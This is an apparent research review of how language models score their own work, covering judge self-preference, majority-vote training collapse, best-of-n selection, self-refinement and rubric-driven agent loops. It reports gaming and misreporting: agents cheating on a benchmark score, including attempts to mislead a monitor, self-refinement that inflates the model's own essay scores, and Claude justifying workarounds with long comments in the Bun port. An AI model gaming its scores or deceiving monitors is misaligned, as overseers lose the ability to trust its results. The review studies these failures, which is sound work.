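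The older evidence on summaries held up less well. GPT-4 was *less* likely to choose its own weaker summary than another model's weaker summary, by 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. There were only 59 and 104 weaker summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones they were, but this result still makes the original finding hard to rely on.

### Length, formatting and tone

Judges also respond to features unrelated to authorship, such as the order of the answers. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that verbosity and sentiment sway judges too.

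These biases can look like self-preference. A model that writes long answers and rates long answers highly will favour its own even if it doesn't recognise them. On LiveCodeBench, the judges' combined ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their outputs and 5.32 for the longest. Longer programs may also be harder to check, so this doesn't prove that the judges favoured length itself.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that train on data they generate, includes a small test of whether rubrics protect against such biases. The test used 150 pairs of answers from RubricBench. The worse answer was likely to appeal to a judge because of its length in 50 pairs, its formatting in another 50 and its tone in the other 50. Nine judges chose between the answers with and without a rubric. The table shows how often four of them chose the better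 answer.

| Judge | Length: without → with | Formatting: without → with | Tone: without → with | Average: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% → 68% | 28% → 74% | 50% → 82% | 36% → 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% → 66% | 40% → 52% | 48% → 74% | 37% → 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% → 78% | 50% → 76% | 50% → 70% | 54% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% → 76% | 46% → 82% | 48% → 94% | 50% → 84% |

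All nine judges improved on all three biases, and their average accuracy rose from about 47% to 75%. With 50 pairs per bias, the differences between individual judges are unreliable, but the overall gain is too large to be chance. A rubric gives the judge something to look for besides polish, but its criteria have to be the right ones, so the gain probably depends on who wrote it. The rubrics here were presumably the human-written ones that come with RubricBench, where judges gained much less from rubrics they had written themselves.

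### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the same model grade its work in a fresh conversation, and two papers give good reason to try it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same output as more correct when the prompt says they wrote it, and that the effect is often larger when the output appears as their own previous turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented them.

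Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested fresh conversations directly, with less encouraging results. Song put 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the model review them. A fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different, and a second review in that session scored worse, at 21.7%. Because Song inserted the errors, the results are weak evidence about whether a model will notice its own mistakes. A fresh context also can't fully solve the problem, because Pombal and colleagues' judges already had one. Their prompts contained the conversation and the criterion, but didn't mention which model wrote the reply.

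Using a judge from another model family removes direct self-preference. A different model from the same family is not enough, because GPT-5 also passed failed outputs from GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a pilot study, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 100 olympiad maths problems and had it revise any answer that a reviewer rejected. It got 52 right without review, 58 when it reviewed its own answers and 64 when gpt-oss-20b reviewed them. Only the gain from 52 to 64 was statistically significant, so the difference between the two reviewers could be chance.

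The two reviewers made different mistakes. Gemini caught 85% of its own wrong answers but also rejected 35% of its correct ones. The other model caught 56% of its wrong answers and rejected 2% of its correct ones. Tanveer describes Gemini's harshness as the opposite of self-preference, but Gemini never reviewed another model's answers, so it may be just as strict with those. The mistaken rejections did little damage because Gemini kept its original answer in 15 of the 18 cases. In the other three, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

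A committee of five judges from five model families, deciding by majority vote, reduced the ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the reductions were not statistically significant for any member. GPT-5 has only one vote in five, so at least two unrelated judges must make the same mistake before the committee passes one of GPT-5's failing programs. The remaining 4.18 therefore can't come from GPT-5's self-preference alone. The faults in GPT-5's programs are probably harder to see. The judges also share some blind spots, since their wrong passes coincided more often than chance would predict even on tests that every model's program had failed.

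Pombal and colleagues say that including accurate judges is the main way to make a committee fairer, but their regression doesn't seem to support this. It predicts the average ratio of the individual members, not the ratio of the committee's vote, and it associates more accurate judges with *higher* ratios.

Giving the judge one criterion at a time doesn't reduce self-preference. On IFEval, it led to slightly more self-preference than giving the judge the whole list, but a separate verdict on each criterion is easier for a person to check. Asking the judge to choose between its own answer and another model's led to much more self-preference than either method, so a model that has to grade itself should grade each answer separately.

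The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. With Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models got worse. When the researchers set a reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at the default setting to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

Objective criteria aren't enough either, since the highest ratio in the study came from unit tests. Such criteria help most when a program checks them, because that removes the need for a judge. For criteria that need a judge, Pombal and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between judges as a warning sign. Dropping the criteria that judges agreed on least reduced self-preference on IFEval. In the curator's rubric, though, this might remove the criterion about a sense of mystery and leave the one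 requiring five artefacts.

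## When self-scoring is circular and when it adds something

Even a judge with no self-preference would grade answers using the same weights that produced them. One objection, then, is that a model can't gain information by consulting itself. If a model has learned the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings, 1067 instead of 1066, asking it to check the date will probably produce 1067 again.

Information theory has an exact version of this objection, the data-processing inequality. Let $T$ be the true answer, $M$ the model's weights, and $S$ any score that the model computes from those weights. Then

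$$I(S;T)\le I(M;T)$$

where $I(M;T)$ is how much knowing $M$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Processing can lose information about the truth but can't add any. More samples or a longer critique don't help, because the extra text also comes from $M$, plus random numbers that have nothing to do with $T$.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this limit but argue that a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. For example, 8,051 determines its own prime factors, so stating them adds no information in the formal sense. Finding them takes a search, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a model may give a high score to a good answer that it rarely produces. Scoring many attempts and training on the best ones would then make the model produce that answer more often.

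This reply needs checking to be easier for the model than answering. With the Hastings date, both rely on the same memory.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's scores add. They had each model answer questions and score its own answers, then compared the answers it rated highly with all of its answers. The generation-verification gap is the difference in quality:

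$$\text{gap}(f)=J\big(f[w(\hat u)]\big)-J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the true average quality of model $f$'s answers, $\hat u$ is the model's own score for an answer, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for answers to keep and 0 for the rest.

If a model gives 100 answers and 40 are right, it might then grade them and pass 30 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 45 answers it keeps, 67% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 27 percentage points. If it had passed 30 right answers and 45 wrong ones, only 40% of the answers it kept would be right, and the gap would be zero. Passing most of the right answers helps only if the judge passes a smaller share of the wrong ones. Calculating $J$ requires the true answers, so a model can't measure its own gap without an external check.

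Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained on raw text with no later training to follow instructions. On the maths problem sets GSM8K and MATH, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading. The smallest models mostly had none, even though they solved some problems. The table shows two other tasks, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

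| Model | Factual questions: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On the factual questions, which came from the Natural Questions dataset, even the largest model gained almost nothing by checking its answers. This fits the Hastings example, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't confirm it either.

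The sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a four-by-four puzzle mostly means looking for repeated numbers, yet only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B nearly tripled its accuracy. Even an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out, and Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of maths checking in their training data but little sudoku checking.

The gains also run out. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models also became less likely to produce a right answer at least once in many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers. These models are old and could write only short answers, so newer reasoning models may have larger gaps. But their gains should also run out once the judge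 can no longer detect differences between their answers.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call the underlying process sharpening, meaning that a model's probability moves onto the replies it already favours. A self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$ measures how certain the model is of a reply, and a fully sharpened model always gives the reply with the highest self-reward. Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability the model assigns to the whole reply.

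A model needs training to give its own most likely reply because it writes one word at a time, and the most likely first word may not begin the most likely reply. Suppose a reply starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings. Each of those replies has a probability of 0.2. The other 40% of replies start with "B", and 90% of those end the same way, which gives that reply a probability of 0.36. A model that picks the most likely word at each step would choose "A" and miss the most likely reply. Finding that reply can require an enormous search, but calculating the probability of any given reply is easy.

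Sharpening also needs the model to produce the favoured reply often enough to learn from it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the likeliest reply to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. If that reply has a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand attempts on average to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling replies and evaluating their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Methods that deliberately explore unusual replies can sometimes do better.

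These proofs only cover reaching the reply with the highest self-reward, so whether that reply is any good has to be tested for each task. Huang and colleagues found that the most likely of 50 sampled replies often beat the reply built by choosing the most likely word at each step, across seven models and six tasks. This is decent evidence that a model's confidence can carry useful information, at least on those tasks.

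### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The purest form of self-scoring rewards a model for confidence or consistency. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers the same question several times, and each reply earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise, with no check on whether that answer is right.

The effect on a single question is easy to calculate. Let $p_a$ be the model's current probability of giving answer $a$, $r_a$ the reward for that answer, and $q_a$ its probability after the update. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

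$$\sum_a q_a r_a-\beta\sum_a q_a\ln\frac{q_a}{p_a}$$

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second penalises moving away from the current model, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The new probabilities must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint, the derivative for each answer is zero when

$$r_a-\beta\left(\ln\frac{q_a}{p_a}+1\right)-\mu=0$$

Solving for $q_a$ gives $p_a e^{r_a/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor only makes the total equal 1, so

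$$q_a=\frac{p_a\,e^{r_a/\beta}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{r_b/\beta}}$$

The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times $\exp(r_a/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$, the majority answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.39, before rescaling. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 30%.

| | Wrong (majority) | Right | Wrong |
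|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one round | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After two rounds | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first round, the majority answer's weight is 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, out of a total of 2.96 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.56, so its share is 0.83. The second round starts from the updated model. If the penalty were still measured against the original model, the majority answer would stay at 0.83.

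The probability of the right answer falls almost to zero, while the probability of a wrong one more than doubles. Both minority answers get the same reward, so the right one never gains on the majority answer. If the majority answer had been right, the same arithmetic would have raised its probability to 0.97.

A reward for confidence works in the same direction. If $r_a$ is the log-probability $\ln p_a$, the update makes $q_a$ proportional to $p_a^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the update cubes each probability and then rescales, so the probabilities of the three answers become 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23.

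This can still raise accuracy across a set of questions. Suppose the model faces ten questions with the same 40–30–30 split, and its most common answer is right on six. Its average accuracy starts at 36%. Two rounds of majority-vote training raise this to 59%, and further rounds bring it close to 60%. By then, the model has almost stopped giving the right answer on the other four questions. It hasn't learned any new answers. A majority vote over enough samples from the untrained model would already have scored 60%, and training only lets the model nearly match that score with a single answer.

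### Early gains, then collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this kind of training over longer runs. (Unsupervised RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, done without the correct answers.) They prove that majority-vote training concentrates a model on its initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays the majority and each update makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence.

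In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 maths problems from the DAPO dataset. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with the correct answers on three maths competitions. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

Five self-generated rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty about the next word led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting and "self-certainty", which rewards next-word predictions that are far from uniform, deteriorated more slowly.

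Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. That goes slightly beyond their evidence, since self-certainty stayed stable in several of their tests, though it improved little.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter maths model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). On two of three training sets, majority voting roughly matched the peak results of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of labelled training, then collapsed after about 400 to 600 steps. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the full reward because the answers always agree.

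Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. Checking accuracy on a small labelled set, 1% of DAPO, showed when to stop training. Training on fixed majority answers from the original model was stable and gave similar results. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they chose those problems by how often the model's answers agreed. Fixed answers prevent the model from drifting towards one answer for everything, but any mistakes in them remain, so the model would still learn the wrong answer in the 40–30–30 example.

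### The starting model matters

Majority voting can only help on questions where the model already tends to be right. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident without any change in whether its top answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Training history also affects how long a model can train on majority-vote rewards before it collapses. In a Qwen2.5 base model, almost none of these rewards matched the correct ones by step 200. In a related model trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, more than 80% were correct throughout. The Llama 3.1 base model failed by step 40. Larger models don't necessarily last longer, since Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

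Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that pretraining mattered, both for self-generated rewards and for training with few or incorrect labels. Qwen models did well in maths and science, where their pretraining was strong, while Llama models did not. Success depended on whether a model's written reasoning supported its answer. Variety in its answers alone predicted little. Further maths pretraining, together with fine-tuning on worked reasoning, helped a small Llama model succeed where it had failed.

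### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues found that over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. This makes majority voting better suited to adapting a model to a small set of questions just before it answers them. On 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse in this setting, though the trained model only modestly outperformed a majority vote by the untrained one.

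He et al. chose 32 training problems on which almost all the majority answers were wrong, and the model's accuracy on other maths problems still rose. It can't have gained from the answers themselves. It may have learned something more general, such as the expected answer format, but this experiment doesn't show what it learned.

The single-question calculation doesn't explain why more problems should be dangerous. It predicts that each question settles on its own majority answer, so the model in the ten-question example would level off at 60%. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, suggests that the collapse happens because questions share the model's weights. Ding's simplified model has $N$ questions with two possible answers each, and describes the lean towards one answer on question $i$ as

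$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects every question, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. For instance, $v$ might be a general bias towards one number or answer format.

Each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ gets a signal from every question. If the questions favour different answers, their effects on $v$ cancel at first. But random sampling creates a small imbalance, which pushes every question slightly towards the same answer. While the model is undecided on most questions, this push reinforces itself. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Ding estimates the number of questions at which collapse begins as

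$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and initial leanings of about 62% to 38%, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, the majority-vote reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing. The number happens to be close to the 512 problems in He and colleagues' experiment, but Ding chose the value of $\lambda$, so the match isn't evidence for the theory.

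Ding also trained a small network to compare sums of digits. A version designed to have no shared push towards one answer never collapsed, and adding the push back caused collapse. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the theory's predictions, based on the network before training, were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network predicted to be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Ding has not yet tested the theory on pretrained language models.

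### When the check is easier than the answer

He and colleagues had more success with a puzzle called Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 2, 5 and 8. Finding 2 × 5 + 8 may take several attempts, but checking it takes little arithmetic. The model wrote a solution, then followed a prompt to check that the solution used each number once and reached the target.

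Training on the model's own verdicts worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted. Their accuracy then recovered to more than 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from just over 60% to over 80%. It worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base model worked with only one.

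He and colleagues group this method with "external" rewards, such as compilers and proof checkers, which they say remain reliable as models improve. That seems too generous, because a language model did the checking here and could be fooled. The paper also mentions a ground-truth scoring function in describing how the reward was calculated, but doesn't make clear whether it affected self-verification training. The result is encouraging for self-scoring on tasks with an easy check, but it doesn't show that a model could have defined success on its own, because the researchers wrote the check themselves.

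### Three kinds of circularity

When a score comes from the model's own confidence, taking more samples doesn't fix the circularity and can make it worse. In tests by He and colleagues, training with majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Avoiding the circularity requires evidence that can contradict the majority, such as a known answer, a program's output or a measurement. Having the model check its answer can also help, as in the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, but only if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them.

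When a model writes the criteria and then applies them, its self-scoring can be circular even if it applies them perfectly. For example, a model asked for a function that counts the days between two dates, "including both", may overlook that phrase when writing both the function and its test, so the wrong function passes. A better judge can't fix faulty criteria. On RubricBench, even human judges did poorly when they used a model's rubrics.

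To break this circle, the model needs information about what the person wants, such as an answer to a clarifying question, a choice between two examples or a criterion the person wrote. The objection from information theory is strongest here. A model may know a lot about what people usually want from an exhibit, but if nothing in its training or the request indicates that this curator wants obscure artefacts, it cannot work that out by reasoning.

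Finally, self-scoring is circular when the same model certifies that the objective matches the goal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model has understood a request correctly. It writes a rubric based on that understanding, then reviews and approves it. If it would have approved the rubric either way, the approval adds no evidence, and the chance is still 80%. Now suppose a person tests the rubric on some examples. A rubric based on the right reading would pass 90% of the time, and one based on a misreading would pass 30% of the time. If the rubric passes, the chance that the model understood the request rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%. A review by another model helps only to the extent that it would catch the mistake.

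He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say that this needs no correct answers, but identifying collapse does require them, because it is defined as the point where fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that the correct answers would give. The majority-vote reward alone would have made the training look like a success, because it kept rising as accuracy fell.

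## Using the score to choose, revise and direct work

The score a model gives its own work can improve results without any training. A system can use it to pick the best of several drafts, revise a draft, or decide when a long piece of work is finished. The weights stay the same, so the model can't drift further towards its own mistakes with each update, as it did under majority-vote training. But a bad score can still lead the system to pick the wrong draft or stop too soon.

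Picking a draft only requires a judge that ranks the drafts correctly. If the judge overrates all its own drafts by 10 points, it still picks the same one. Deciding whether the work is finished requires an absolute standard, so the same 10-point error could make the agent stop early.

### Best of n

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a score:

1. The model writes $n$ answers to the same request.
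2. A judge scores each answer.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

The process stops after $n$ answers, even if all of them are bad.

The winner's score is usually too high, because picking the top score also picks lucky errors. Suppose the true quality of the drafts has standard deviation $q$, the judge's errors have standard deviation $e$, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with the average draft, the winner's expected advantages are

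$$\text{in score: } m_n\sqrt{q^2+e^2}\qquad\text{in quality: } \frac{m_n\,q^2}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}$$

With 16 drafts, $m_n$ is about 1.77. If $q$ and $e$ are both one point, the winner looks 2.5 points better than average but is only 1.25 points better. With 150 drafts, it looks 3.7 points better but is only 1.9 points better. More drafts keep helping in this example, though slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that heavy selection can do harm if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

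Scoring the winner again gives a fairer estimate if the judge's errors are random, but not if they are systematic.

Some systems instead keep generating until a draft passes. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. If a fifth of the drafts are good, the first one to pass is good 53% of the time. If only one in twenty is good, that falls to 19%. This method is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where good drafts are rarest, even though the judge has approved every draft it returns.

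### Criticism and revision

A model can also use its criticism to improve a single draft. Madaan and colleagues popularised this approach with *Self-Refine* (2023), in which one model does everything with three different prompts:

1. It writes a first answer.
2. It criticises the answer.
3. It rewrites the answer using the criticism, then returns to step 2.

In one of their examples, a user expresses interest in table tennis. The model criticises its first reply for giving no information about the game, then writes a more engaging one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes stopping either after a fixed number of rounds or once the quality of the output levels off. The second method needs a reliable measure of quality, because the score may also stop rising when the judge fails to detect the remaining faults.

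In early tests, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and that revision sometimes made their answers worse. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will also prompt the model to change right ones.

With essays, the score was unreliable. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan and colleagues had one model write essays, grade them and revise them using its own feedback. Human annotators graded the essays by the same criteria. The model's scores rose over the rounds without a matching rise in the human scores. The model had not been trained to raise its score, but learned what its judge scored highly from the feedback in its context.

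Newer evidence on reasoning is more mixed. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let them continue. A range of open-weight models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it. Even models without special training for long reasoning did this, so the 2023 conclusion now looks too broad. But an inserted error is probably easier for a model to catch than one of its own, because it may be too implausible for the model to have written itself.

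The blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* found and the statistically uncertain gain from self-review in Tanveer's 2026 pilot are further reasons for caution. It seems that current models can correct many of their slips, but that an extra round of self-review still doesn't guarantee a better answer.

### Agents that work to a rubric

Developers can now buy a revision loop as part of a product. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of its Managed Agents service, has the user describe the result they want and supply a rubric. The process then runs as follows:

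1. The agent works on the task and saves its files.
2. A grader with a separate context scores each criterion independently.
3. If the work falls short, the grader explains which criteria failed and the agent revises.

The loop ends when the grader passes the work, the agent reaches its iteration limit, the user interrupts, or the rubric doesn't fit the task. The limit is three iterations by default and can be set as high as 20. An agent that reaches the limit still leaves its files behind, so the user needs to check why the loop stopped.

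Anthropic's example is a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco from its expected cash flows. One criterion requires revenue data from the last five fiscal years, which is easy to check. Another requires "reasonable" growth assumptions, which leaves the grader to judge the hardest part of a valuation. Anthropic warns in its documentation that vague criteria make grading noisy.

A user without a rubric can give Claude a good example of the kind of work they want, have it analyse what makes the example good, and turn the analysis into criteria. The example gives Claude some evidence of what the user wants, though Claude may still pick out the wrong features. Grading in a separate context keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the grader, but it doesn't remove self-preference if the same model does the work and grades it.

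The grader is more useful when it can check the work against something the agent didn't write. In *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example from Anthropic, an agent writes a research brief and the grader opens every link and checks every quotation. A made-up quotation would fail, however convincing it sounded. But checking quotations can't establish whether the agent chose the right sources, so that part of the rubric still depends on the model's judgement.

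According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the writing tool Spiral scores drafts against its publisher's editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only those that score high enough. People supplied much of this standard, but a judge still has to recognise the user's voice, and, as is usual with this kind of filtering, a bad draft can pass.

### Porting Bun with an existing test suite

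Some large projects come with a much firmer standard. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

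He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical one:

1. One copy translated a file or fixed an error.
2. At least two others reviewed the change in separate contexts, with instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong.
3. Another copy applied their feedback, and the loop moved on to the next file or error.

Early workflows ran until the code compiled, and later ones until the tests passed. The reviewers found real bugs, including one where the program would have freed the same memory twice, but Sumner used the tests rather than their approval to decide when the port was finished. He merged it only after Bun's existing test suite had passed in full on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He reports that nobody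 skipped or deleted any tests.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, calls this a crucial enabling factor. The tests already existed and didn't depend on Claude's reading of the task, unlike tests that a model writes for its own code.

Sumner also had to supervise the process. At one point, Claude was writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says the problem stopped within hours.

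Even this test suite was a proxy, and Sumner's team later found 19 regressions, all since fixed. In one, the translated code put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so live reloading worked in debug builds but broke for some projects in release builds. The new version also failed a test that required an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the new parser used less memory and could read the file.

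The tests mainly measured whether the port behaved like the original, while Sumner's goal was to make Bun more stable. Other measurements are more direct evidence of stability. After 2,000 builds in one process, the new version used 609 MB of memory and the old one used 6,745 MB, though some of that improvement came from work after the port. Sumner puts the port's cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. He also estimates, from an informed but untested guess, that three engineers would have needed a year to do it.

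### Automated researchers with a benchmark to raise

When no test suite defines success, researchers can choose a score for agents to raise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, one kind at a time. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

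Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. In each round, an agent:

1. read a shared review of the literature and the results so far;
2. proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results;
3. submitted its code to a monitor, which checked for rule-breaking;
4. trained the small model for about 30 minutes;
5. sent the model to a separate evaluator and shared the score.

The agents stopped after 48 hours or when progress levelled off. They changed the small models' weights but not their own, and used the scores only to decide what to try next.

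Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark $b$, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so they couldn't make up for a failure on one benchmark by doing well on the others. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

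For each of the ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. This matters more than the score the agents were raising, because that score was the best of roughly 150 noisy results per problem. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over.

The top methods also beat proposals from experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans attempted. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise a proposal after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

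Some agents tried to exploit the score, and the researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, which is best-of-n selection on noise alone. One such attempt reached the top three. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on whether a flagged attempt was cheating, so the 2.4% rate is partly a self-assessment. A human review of a random sample of unflagged attempts would help estimate how many cases of cheating the system missed.

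Two further experiments moved closer to self-scoring. In one, agents could pursue only methods that a model judged novel. Novelty scores rose well above those of the human ideas. In a separate audit of behaviour, the chosen method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated, because the agent was trying to raise this same audit score and tested more than 50 solutions.

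Agents can raise a proxy without making real gains. An earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, had agents repeatedly optimise code. On KernelBench, a set of tasks for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the proxy without improving results on the real task. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The hidden benchmark makes the alignment results more convincing.

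### Research papers with no fixed measure

An agent is harder to direct when the goal is simply to produce good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting changes in data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and money for experiments. An author of each original paper then helped grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

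The agents worked in a loop of experiments, writing and review. They got reviews from three outside AI review tools and from a subagent that could see only the finished paper and a review form. They could keep revising until their self-review recommended acceptance or time ran out.

Neither agent's self-review ever recommended acceptance. The human reviewers also clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. This is almost the reverse of the 2024 essay study, in which the model's scores rose but the human scores didn't. Reviewing in a separate context may have helped, since the essay writer and its judge shared one. But the self-reviewer may also reject every paper. Kirgis and colleagues can't rule this out, because neither agent produced a good paper for it to accept.

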